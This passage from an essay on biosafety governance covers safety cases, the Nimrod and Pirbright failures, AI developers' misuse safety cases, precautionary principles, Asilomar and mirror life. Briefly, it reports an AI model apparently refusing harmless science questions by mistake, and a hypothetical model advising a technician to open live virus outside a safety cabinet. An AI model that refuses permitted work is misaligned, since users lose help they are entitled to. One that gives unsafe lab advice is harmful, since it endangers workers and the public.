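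A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Some defeaters contradict a claim. In the pump example, if someone reports allergic reactions to the pump's materials and the log doesn't list that hazard, the log is incomplete. Other defeaters only weaken the support for a claim. If the people who compiled the log had no experience with pumps, the log might still be complete, but a reviewer has less reason to think so.

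Hawkins gives authors five ways to respond to a doubt: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add evidence about the quality of the work, place requirements on the system's operators, or monitor for the problem. He wants authors to look for defeaters each time they split a claim, rather than leaving this to a reviewer at the end, when the design is hard to change. He also wants them to keep the answered defeaters in the file so that readers can see what the team considered.

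### Two notations

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed goal-structuring notation (GSN), and the British consultancy Adelard developed claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). Both build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s account of everyday reasoning. The table is based on Hawkins for GSN and on *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) for CAE.

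| Part of the case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| What the author wants to show | Goal | Claim |
| How the support leads to it | Strategy | Argument |
| Test results, records, analyses | Solution | Evidence |
| Definitions and assumptions | Context, attached to a goal or strategy | Side claim, attached to an argument |
| Doubts | Challenge, with a dotted arrow to its target | Defeater |

In practice, GSN and CAE differ in emphasis. GSN gives scope its own box, which helps when people are likely to apply a case outside the setting it covers. CAE requires the author to state the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, so a missing reason is easier to spot than in GSN, where a strategy may describe only how the author divided the goal. A biosafety committee could use either, or a numbered list in plain prose.

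Large diagrams can impress people without informing them. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who had investigated a fatal aircraft fire, told nuclear engineers that he had seen GSN drawings yards long. In that speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

### What an argument can establish without a probability

An argument without numbers can show that every listed hazard has a safeguard and that somebody has tested each safeguard under realistic conditions. It can also show what would have to be false for the claim to fail.

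A safety case is especially good at showing that a claim lacks support, because one broken link in the argument is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported if it has a defeater (a reason to doubt it) that the team has not yet investigated. Every claim above it then counts as unsupported too, up to the top-level claim. A committee that follows this rule can refuse a proposal without estimating the risk.

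But a purely qualitative argument can't show how rare an accident is. Two laboratories could have equally sound arguments even if their risks differ tenfold. A regulator with only qualitative cases therefore can't compare a laboratory's risk with a break-even probability or add up the risk from thirty laboratories.

Reviewers still have to decide how much confidence a case deserves. One simple measure is the share of defeaters resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. An author can also inflate this share by raising and resolving nine trivial defeaters while leaving one serious one open. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers the severity of defeaters as well as their number. *Defeater Cards* (2026) asks authors to record why they dismissed a defeater, so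 that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

Verbal grades of confidence can make a weak safety case look sound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows an author to call confidence in a claim "adequate". If a top claim needs 20 independent sub-claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, each might be graded "adequate" even though the chance that all of them hold is only 36%.

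Reviewers should probably spend most of their time on the few sub-claims whose failure would do the most damage. For each one, they can ask what the test would have shown if the claim were false. If the result would have been the same, it isn't evidence for the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, lists other warning signs, including expert judgment that always favours the operator and early assumptions that are presented as facts in later chapters.

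### What the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression. The fleet had a safety case, completed the year before.

The UK government published Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The safety case was the best opportunity to find the flaws that designers had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

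The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work. It left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, Hazard H73, had both labels. BAE's representatives did not tell the Ministry of Defence how much remained unfinished. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

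The safety case listed the fatal hazard, but nobody had assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave attributes this largely to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record without a disaster is weak evidence about rare accidents, as the 3/*N* rule shows, and this record included earlier faults. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

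If everybody already believes an aircraft is safe, writing the safety case becomes a clerical task. The regulations required a document, and the contractor supplied one. Very few of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft knew the safety case existed, and the full version could be read on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. The ministry was also under heavy pressure to cut costs.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give crews and mechanics a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they are managing risk and not assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two York specialists whose views he shared, suggested that the top claim should be "the risks are controlled", with a list of the places where more work is needed.

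Renaming the document is probably the least useful of these measures, because a team can assume that risks are under control as easily as it can assume safety. Involving the crews would have mattered more, and so would a regulator able to refuse an unfinished case. The ministry created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, after the inquiry.

Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, thinks even careful work can be biased, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Hawkins accepts this danger but thinks a continuous search for defeaters reduces it. The Nimrod safety case can't settle the disagreement, because it was poor work by any standard.

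### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nobody has shown that safety cases do more good than other uses of the same effort. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on the question. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to play down the evidence. They considered reports of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". The main earlier study relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Sujan, Habli and colleagues had also pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), after reviewing practice in several industries.

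Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, observes that it is difficult to prove that a safety case prevented something that didn't happen. The same obstacle makes laboratory accidents hard to measure. Major accidents are rare and many other things affect them, and no company will build the same plant twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack this kind of evidence.

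A smaller experiment would be feasible. Researchers could hide known faults in descriptions of 20 laboratories, give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half a conventional checklist, and count the faults each group finds. This would test whether safety cases help reviewers find more faults, which is the main reason to expect them to save lives, but it wouldn't show that they do save lives.

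### The nearest equivalents in biosafety

Biosafety practice has many of the parts of a safety case but rarely combines them. In Britain, laboratories that handle the most dangerous animal viruses need a licence. In 2007 the licences for the Pirbright site in Surrey required staff to work in negative-pressure rooms and to filter all exhaust air. Each year, contractors tested the filters and the laboratories calibrated their sterilisers with several temperature sensors. Each of these requirements amounts to a claim about one barrier, supported by evidence.

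Licence conditions also have legal force. The Pirbright Institute later pleaded guilty to breaching its licence and was fined £22,000, although no virus had escaped.

A licence usually sets conditions without giving the argument that connects them. A laboratory can meet every condition even though nobody has explained why those conditions are enough, or who is responsible for the risks they don't cover. A layers-of-protection analysis supplies part of that argument for a single accident. A researcher's signed attestation that a project is safe or exempt supplies none of it.

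There is very little evidence on how well safety cases work in biological laboratories. Published safety cases for whole laboratories are hard to find, and no study seems to compare laboratories that use them with laboratories that don't. The best available substitute is to ask whether a safety case would have exposed the fault behind a known accident beforehand.

### The drains at Pirbright

In 2007, the Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a private company, shared the Pirbright site. The institute studied small amounts of foot-and-mouth virus, while Merial grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. That August, cattle on two nearby farms caught a strain that both organisations were using and that is not believed to circulate in nature.

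*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) concluded there was very little doubt that the virus came from the site. Spratt's group couldn't tell which organisation it came from, but judged leaking drains the most likely route. Lorries that had driven over contaminated soil may then have carried the virus towards the first farm. Nobody had clear evidence of live virus in the effluent or the soil, so the route remains unproven.

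Both organisations disinfected their liquid waste with chemicals. The waste then ran through shared underground pipes to a plant that held it in caustic soda for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. Government inspectors knew that live virus might survive the disinfection, so they counted the pipes as part of the highest level of containment. A safety case would have needed a top claim such as "No infectious foot-and-mouth virus escapes from the site in liquid waste". The table reconstructs the main sub-claims from Spratt's findings.

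| Sub-claim | Evidence available before the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Disinfection leaves little live virus in the waste | Published data on the disinfectants, but no validation on Merial's semi-solid waste |
| The pipes and manholes don't leak | No sign of regular thorough inspections, and letters since 2003 about replacing the pipes |
| The caustic soda plant kills any remaining virus | A simple and generally reliable process, but two valve failures in 2006 released waste early |
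| Heavy rain doesn't overload the system | Rain had overloaded the plant in August 2006 and halted work |

The first sub-claim was very doubtful. Merial separated cell debris from each batch and left it in citric acid for two or three days without stirring. Its site director thought that as much as 10% of the virus might remain in the debris. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of that virus, the two batches grown in July would have sent a billion infectious units into the pipe. Disinfection could not plausibly destroy all the virus, so safety depended on the second sub-claim, that the pipes didn't leak.

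A reviewer who asked for the latest inspection report on the pipes would probably have found the gap within a day. After the outbreak, a drain survey commissioned by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and a manhole that could overflow.

Even so, a careless review could have missed the problem. The claim required pipes that let nothing out, but the survey found nothing that would be a major concern in an ordinary drain. A reviewer who asked only whether the pipes were in reasonable condition might have accepted them.

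A safety case could also have missed the problem because of its scope. If each organisation had written its own, Merial might have stopped at its own boundary, and the institute might have assumed that the incoming waste was already harmless. The institute's safety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in the pipe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists incomplete claims about external services among the common faults in nuclear safety cases. Inspection had a similar gap, because two government bodies divided the work at Merial and didn't exchange their reports.

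Merial's licence could have added to the confusion. It required chemical treatment to leave the virus "no longer infectious" before material left the laboratory. Yet in 2004 the agriculture ministry, Defra, told Merial it still regarded the treated waste as potentially contaminated. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published (UPDATED)* (2007), HSE found that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste. These positions are consistent only if the pipe counts as part of the laboratory, in which case somebody should have been proving that it was leakproof.

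Finding the fault might not have led anybody to fix it. The institute, Merial and Defra had been discussing new pipes for four years, but the cost and disagreement over Merial's share of the responsibility had slowed progress. The pipes had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so it would have been easy to argue, as with the Nimrod, that the system was safe anyway. Defra also had mixed interests, since it licensed the site and funded about 65% of the institute's work there.

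According to the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*, Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations after the outbreak, believed that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked. That is plausible, though easier to say in hindsight. A safety case would very likely have exposed the fault at Pirbright, but it would have prevented the escape only if somebody had been willing to stop vaccine production until the drains were repaired.

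### AI developers write about misuse

AI companies and researchers have adapted safety cases to biological risk, but mainly to address deliberate misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two arguments for releasing a model. One is that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious misuse (an inability argument), and the other is that safeguards keep the risk tolerable even if the model is capable enough (a control argument). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) develops a similar argument, whose top claim is that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm from misuse above a set threshold.

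Company policies can be much less detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 2% for risk modelling because the policy didn't define a method. The same policy describes biological threats only in terms of weapons.

The European Union's rules leave more room for a safety case to cover accidents. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these providers must identify systemic risks before major decisions such as a release. The code lists major accidents among its examples of such risks and gives particular attention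 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A provider could therefore include a claim about laboratory accidents in its safety case.

The EU's work on biology has so far concentrated on access to dangerous capabilities. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Commission, as part of a group that monitors how AI might widen access to such threats. Specialised biological models may fall outside the AI Act's duties. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act ambiguous about whether it covers models such as ESM3, which designs proteins, and argues that covering them would be desirable.

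None of these safety cases or policies includes a claim about accidents by legitimate users, and the misuse arguments can't simply substitute for one. An inability argument is reassuring about attackers because a weak model gives them little help. But a weak model may be more likely to recommend the wrong disinfectant to an honest technician or leave out a step. Controls that screen out suspicious users don't help either, because the technician passes the screening.

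Misuse safeguards might even make users less safe, for example if a model refuses to explain how to clean up a spill. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to four leading AI models and found that one apparently refused some by mistake.

### A claim about honest users

A short safety case for accidents could start with one laboratory. Suppose trained staff at a university use an AI model to write protocols for work with seasonal flu at biosafety level 2. They propose the top claim "No AI-written protocol leads staff to handle live virus under weaker containment than the biosafety committee approved". It rests on three sub-claims:

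1. A biosafety officer reviews every protocol before anyone uses it. The evidence is an approval log and a software lock that prevents printing without the officer's signature.
2. The officer notices when a protocol specifies too little containment. The evidence is a blind test in which the officer caught all 60 faults that colleagues had planted.
3. Staff follow the version that the officer approved. The evidence is a series of 40 unannounced checks at the bench.

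The argument is that a faulty protocol can cause harm only if it skips the review, passes it, or changes afterwards. The case assumes that the committee's containment requirements were right.

One defeater concerns workload. During the test, the officer reviewed ten protocols a day, but the model now produces fifty. The test result is still accurate, but it no longer supports the second sub-claim, because a hurried officer may miss more. The laboratory can repeat the test at fifty a day or limit approvals to ten. The limit is safer, but it gives up much of the speed that made the model attractive.

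The other defeater comes from the bench checks. In two of the 40 checks, an experiment was failing and the technician asked the model how to rescue it. One technician followed the model's advice and opened a tube of live virus outside the safety cabinet. That contradicts both the third sub-claim and the top claim, and more evidence of the officer's skill can't resolve either contradiction. The laboratory has to send every change back to the officer, then repeat the checks. Until then, the committee should treat the top claim as unsupported.

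Even after both repairs, the words "no protocol" are too strong. By the 3/*N* rule, an officer who catches 60 faults out of 60 could still be missing up to 5% of faults overall. At ten protocols a day, the laboratory approves about 2,500 a year. If one in 50 arrives with too little containment, the officer sees 50 faulty protocols a year and might miss two or three. A committee could reasonably accept that for seasonal flu, if satisfied that the remaining safeguards would contain a slip, but should not accept it for a bird flu strain altered to spread between mammals.

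## Setting a precautionary default and a burden of proof

A committee that rejects a safety case, or is still waiting for one, has to decide what the laboratory may do in the meantime. If it says nothing, the work usually continues. A precautionary default makes this decision in advance, for example by keeping an unknown virus at high containment until somebody has shown how it spreads. The idea comes mostly from environmental law, where it is called the precautionary principle. People have argued about it for decades, partly because they use the name for rules that have little in common.

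### The parts of a precautionary rule

Suppose a university team has found an unknown virus in bats and wants to grow it in human cells at biosafety level 2. Its genes resemble those of a virus that infects people, but nobody knows whether this one does. A rule for such agents must state what triggers it, what the team must or must not do while it applies, who has to show what to whom and how convincingly, and what ends it. Each part can be made milder or stricter.

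| Part | Milder setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Somebody has evidence that the virus infects human cells | Nobody has ruled out that it infects people |
| Meanwhile | Work at level 3 | No work with live virus |
| Burden of proof | The committee must show that level 2 is unsafe | The team must show the committee that level 2 is safe |
| Standard | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
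| End | Lapses after a year unless the committee renews it | Lasts until a regulator repeals it |

Changing one row can turn a weak rule into a strong one. If every setting were mild, the rule wouldn't apply to the bat virus, because nobody has tested that virus on human cells. Changing only the trigger would extend the rule to almost every newly discovered virus.

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, covers any threat of harm, doesn't mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers rules like Rio's so sensible that no reasonable person could object. They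 also demand very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions complies with the Rio text as long as scientific uncertainty isn't the excuse. Under the Rio text, the bat team couldn't refuse level 3 on the grounds that the danger is unproven, but it could refuse on the grounds that the level 3 laboratory is fully booked.

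The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein uses, distinguishes four kinds of rule. The mildest allows, but does not require, a regulator to act without proof of harm. A margin-of-safety rule keeps an activity well below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. A best-available-technology rule would require the best containment there is for the bat virus, unless the team shows that the work carries no appreciable risk. A prohibitory rule would ban the work unless the team shows the same thing. The last two rules have the same trigger and burden of proof, but if the team can't meet that burden, only the best-available-technology rule lets the experiment go ahead.

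### Who has to show what

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a reversed burden of proof does not have to require absolute certainty of safety, though people often think it does. The rule can set any threshold. Who carries the burden also affects how much anybody learns. If an activity counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its proponents may prefer not to investigate. For example, a team that never tests its virus on human cells will never find the evidence that would trigger precautions. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) makes this a main argument for putting the burden on industry, since firms must then research the risks of what they sell.

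The burden can also be shared. An opponent first has to offer some evidence of a serious threat, and the proponent then has to supply specified information to get approval. This suits biosafety committees, which rarely have laboratories of their own. The committee could point to the related human virus, and the team would then have to run the tests.

A stricter standard of proof lets fewer dangerous agents through but holds back more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 new viruses could cause an outbreak, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. If one clean test ends the restriction, 786 viruses leave high containment, including two dangerous ones, and 196 harmless ones stay. If the rule requires two clean tests, and their errors are independent, dangerous viruses leave about a tenth as often, but 353 harmless ones stay. No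 number of tests eliminates the danger, so the rule has to specify how many clean tests are enough.

The interim measure must also let the team gather the evidence needed to lift it. At level 3, the team can test its virus on human cells. A ban on all live work would prevent those tests and could last indefinitely, because no one could get the results needed to end it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the precautionary principle by the economist Alan Randall, who wants precautions both to protect people and to produce information about the threat. He would accept weaker evidence of danger as grounds for a precaution that is likely to produce such information.

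### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects that regulation creates risks too, which he considers a worse problem than the ruinous expense critics usually cite. Long trials keep bad drugs off the market, but they also keep good ones from patients who need them. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water could lead local suppliers to close, leaving people to use private wells with more arsenic in them. Applied consistently, the principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating.

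Growing the bat virus could lead to its release, but refusing to grow it could leave doctors without a diagnostic test if the virus spreads to people naturally, or prompt the team to send its samples to a laboratory with weaker containment. All of these are possible risks to health, so the strong principle rules out both approval and refusal.

Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one risk at a time. Losses bother them more than forgone gains, they tend to assume that nature is benign, and they notice vivid dangers more than dull ones. That seems right about laboratories, because an escaped virus would make the news and someone would be blamed for it, but neither would happen if a vaccine was never developed.

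The philosopher Neil Manson reached a similar conclusion by analysing the principle's components. Turner and Hartzell explain that he finds three in every version: a damage condition (how bad the harm is), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence is) and a remedy. When the damage condition is "catastrophic" and the knowledge condition is "merely possible", the result is what Manson calls the catastrophe principle. It has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, studying the bat virus might start a pandemic, but failing to study it might leave the world defenceless against one.

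Turner and Hartzell see a problem with the obvious repair, which is to demand better evidence before the rule applies. They argue that a principle meant for cases of scientific uncertainty stops working in them if it requires too much evidence. If the rule requires proof that the bat virus spreads between people, it will apply only after the dangerous experiments are over.

Sachs's defence answers part of this objection. The team can use a burden of proof to decide which tests to run without treating every option as forbidden. But the committee can't use it to judge what would be lost by refusing permission, and nobody applies on behalf of the patients who might have needed the vaccine.

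### Gardiner's catastrophes

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner replies by limiting the principle to cases where it is plausible. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin everywhere would be absurdly cautious, since it would mean giving up any gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions based on the work of John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

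If the team wants to grow the bat virus mainly out of curiosity, and could learn nearly as much from its genetic sequence, the extra gain is small and Gardiner's rule favours not growing it. If villagers near the cave are already falling ill, the gain could be large and refusing could also end in an epidemic, so the conditions are not met and the rule does not apply.

Other cautious-sounding rules can disagree with maximin. Minimax regret, which some writers prefer, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the conflict with an example about a dying lake. The same numbers work for the virus, where an epidemic scores −12 and the costs and risks of the study score −5.

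| | Epidemic that the study would prevent | No epidemic | Epidemic that the study can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the virus | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Don't grow it | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the team refuses the study because the worst outcome is −17 if it goes ahead and −12 if it refuses. Under minimax regret, the study proceeds because the maximum regret is 5 points for going ahead (in the second and third columns) and 7 for refusing (in the first). A committee that promises only to be precautionary hasn't said which rule it will use.

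Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap measure that is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, but real disputes involve hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule or formula can capture precaution. Steel's objection is fair as philosophy but matters less to a committee, because somebody still has to decide the easy cases, and Gardiner's conditions are a reasonable checklist for recognising them.

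### Steel's consistency test

Steel keeps Manson's three components but lets the user adjust them within two constraints. First, uncertainty must not justify inaction against a serious threat. Second, the precaution must be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

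In practice, a committee would also apply the rule to the precaution it proposes. Suppose it considers banning work on the bat virus because a catastrophe is possible. A catastrophe is also possible if it bans the work, so that version of the rule fails and the committee has to require stronger evidence. It could require "a scientifically plausible way for this to cause a catastrophe". Growing the virus at level 2 might meet that requirement, because a close relative infects people and a worker could inhale the virus after a spill. The ban meets it only if the virus is likely to reach people anyway and this team's work would make a real difference to the response. If nobody is ill, the ban is consistent. Moving the work to level 3 is also consistent, and if it would also meet the committee's safety target, it is the more efficient choice because far less knowledge would be lost.

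If villagers are already ill, the ban fails the consistency test, but level 3 probably still passes because it delays the work by weeks rather than preventing it. Steel's method therefore gives a result in the case where Gardiner's gave none, and it meets Sunstein's objection by requiring the committee to consider both sets of risks.

It still requires judgment. Manson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel never makes clear what counts as catastrophic or irreversible. He also fears that harms will count two or three times, because Steel allows caution into the science, the choice of decision rule and the rule itself. The committee can guard against this by asking its scientists for their honest best estimate and adding the safety margin once, openly. Otherwise the margins multiply and overstate the risk, much as the biases in the Kansas assessment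 multiplied to understate it.

### From a pause to a scale

Biologists' precautionary rule for recombinant DNA research began as a complete stop and ended as routine permission. In the early 1970s, they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species and copying it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

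In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join bacterial DNA to animal virus DNA. The scientists admitted that they were relying on judgments about potential risk, since there were hardly any data. The pause was voluntary, but researchers seem to have kept to it. Any biologist could tell whether it applied to an experiment, and it had an end because the scientists also called for an international meeting to decide what should come next.

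That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. A retrospective in The Scientist 25 years later called it "contentious and grueling". *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work could resume, provided that scientists made containment part of each experiment's design and matched it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The participants knew that their first estimates would be largely intuitive, so they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as the assessments changed.

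They ranked experiments mainly by the source of the DNA. DNA from mammals and birds needed more containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it was more likely to carry something that could infect people. The scheme combined physical barriers with the use of weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained prohibited, including copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

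NIH turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, and researchers could use more of one to make up for less of the other. Copying random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, required either P4 with EK2 bacteria or P3 with the further weakened EK3 bacteria. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, but private companies could legally ignore them. Each institution they covered had to set up a review committee, the predecessor of today's institutional biosafety committees.

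NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and lowered the containment required for many others. By the early 1980s, most routine work with the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

### What evidence allowed the relaxation

Much of the evidence concerned the bacterium K-12. When volunteers swallowed it, it soon disappeared from their guts. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn such a weak strain into one that could cause an epidemic. This evidence was good but applied almost entirely to K-12, so NIH relaxed the rules for that strain first.

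NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears directly. Working at the highest containment level, they put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. In some other forms, the recombinant DNA could still infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The experiment covered only one virus, but the scientists had chosen conditions likely to reveal a danger, so the negative result was useful evidence.

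A discovery from outside safety research also helped. In 1977 biologists found that animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells edit out and bacteria generally can't. A bacterium carrying a random piece of animal DNA was therefore much less likely to make a working animal protein than people at Asilomar had feared.

Finally, nobody had reported an illness. When MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, published a history of the Asilomar conference, it noted that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a success for scientists who saw a danger coming. Others conclude from the same clean record that the exercise was unnecessary. While the strict rules were in force, the record couldn't show which view was right, because either way we would expect no disasters.

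A decade without a disaster is weak evidence that research is safe if the research was contained. Suppose that in 1976 a committee gave even odds to two possibilities: the research was harmless, or it would cause an average of one disaster per decade without containment. Suppose also that containment prevents 99% of disasters. After a contained decade with no disaster, the probability that the research is dangerous is still just under 50%. After a second disaster-free decade, with the same amount of work but no containment, it falls to 27%. If laboratories do five times as much work in that second decade, it falls below 1%.

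The years after the early restrictions on ordinary cloning were relaxed are far more informative than the years before. Laboratories have since done an enormous amount of this work with little containment and no known outbreak, and most of those restrictions now look unnecessary. This record doesn't show that controls were unnecessary for the experiments that stayed tightly restricted, such as those with toxin genes, and it doesn't rule out occasional minor infections, which laboratories often fail to notice or report.

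The rule wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Nobody knew in 1974 what the mouse experiment would show, and a few years of extra containment was a modest burden to accept while finding out. The rule deserves more credit for allowing research that could prove it wrong than for preventing any disaster. NIH acted on the results of that research.

### Why mirror life is different

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror image, and a few researchers had begun working towards a mirror-image cell. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists called for that work to stop.

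Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common enough in nature. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species. They estimate that nobody will be able to make such an organism for at least a decade.

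All of this is inference from molecules to an organism that nobody has built, and Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty. Still, most of them began as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Scientists with that history are unlikely to exaggerate the risk, because they are arguing against their own research.

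They propose that, by default, nobody should create mirror organisms and funders should not support attempts to, unless compelling evidence emerges that the dangers are not extraordinary. Matching containment to risk, as Asilomar did, would not be enough here. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and once a contained version existed, somebody could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out. Researchers working with K-12 could start carefully and learn from small failures, but the first escape of a mirror bacterium might be irreversible.

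The proposal also passes the philosophers' tests more easily than the bat virus case did. It passes Gardiner's because nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is plainly unacceptable, and the benefits given up are small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. It passes Steel's consistency test because the absence of mirror bacteria could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

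Where the prohibition starts determines which research can continue. Adamala and colleagues would forbid some precursors, such as a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks. They want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and they want most work on synthetic cells to continue. An interview published by Stanford University (2024) makes the same distinction and describes the chemical synthesis of mirror proteins as free of these risks. Researchers can therefore still gather evidence by studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, without building an organism.

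Supporters have since tried to turn the warning into a commitment. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists involved say they passionately defend free research and seldom call for bans. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a joint statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In Think Global Health, some of the signatories argue that scientific self-restraint is not enough and that governments need durable policies. They are probably right, because the 1974 pause had to hold for only a few months among a small group of specialists, whereas this one may have to hold for decades.

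### Where precautionary rules go wrong

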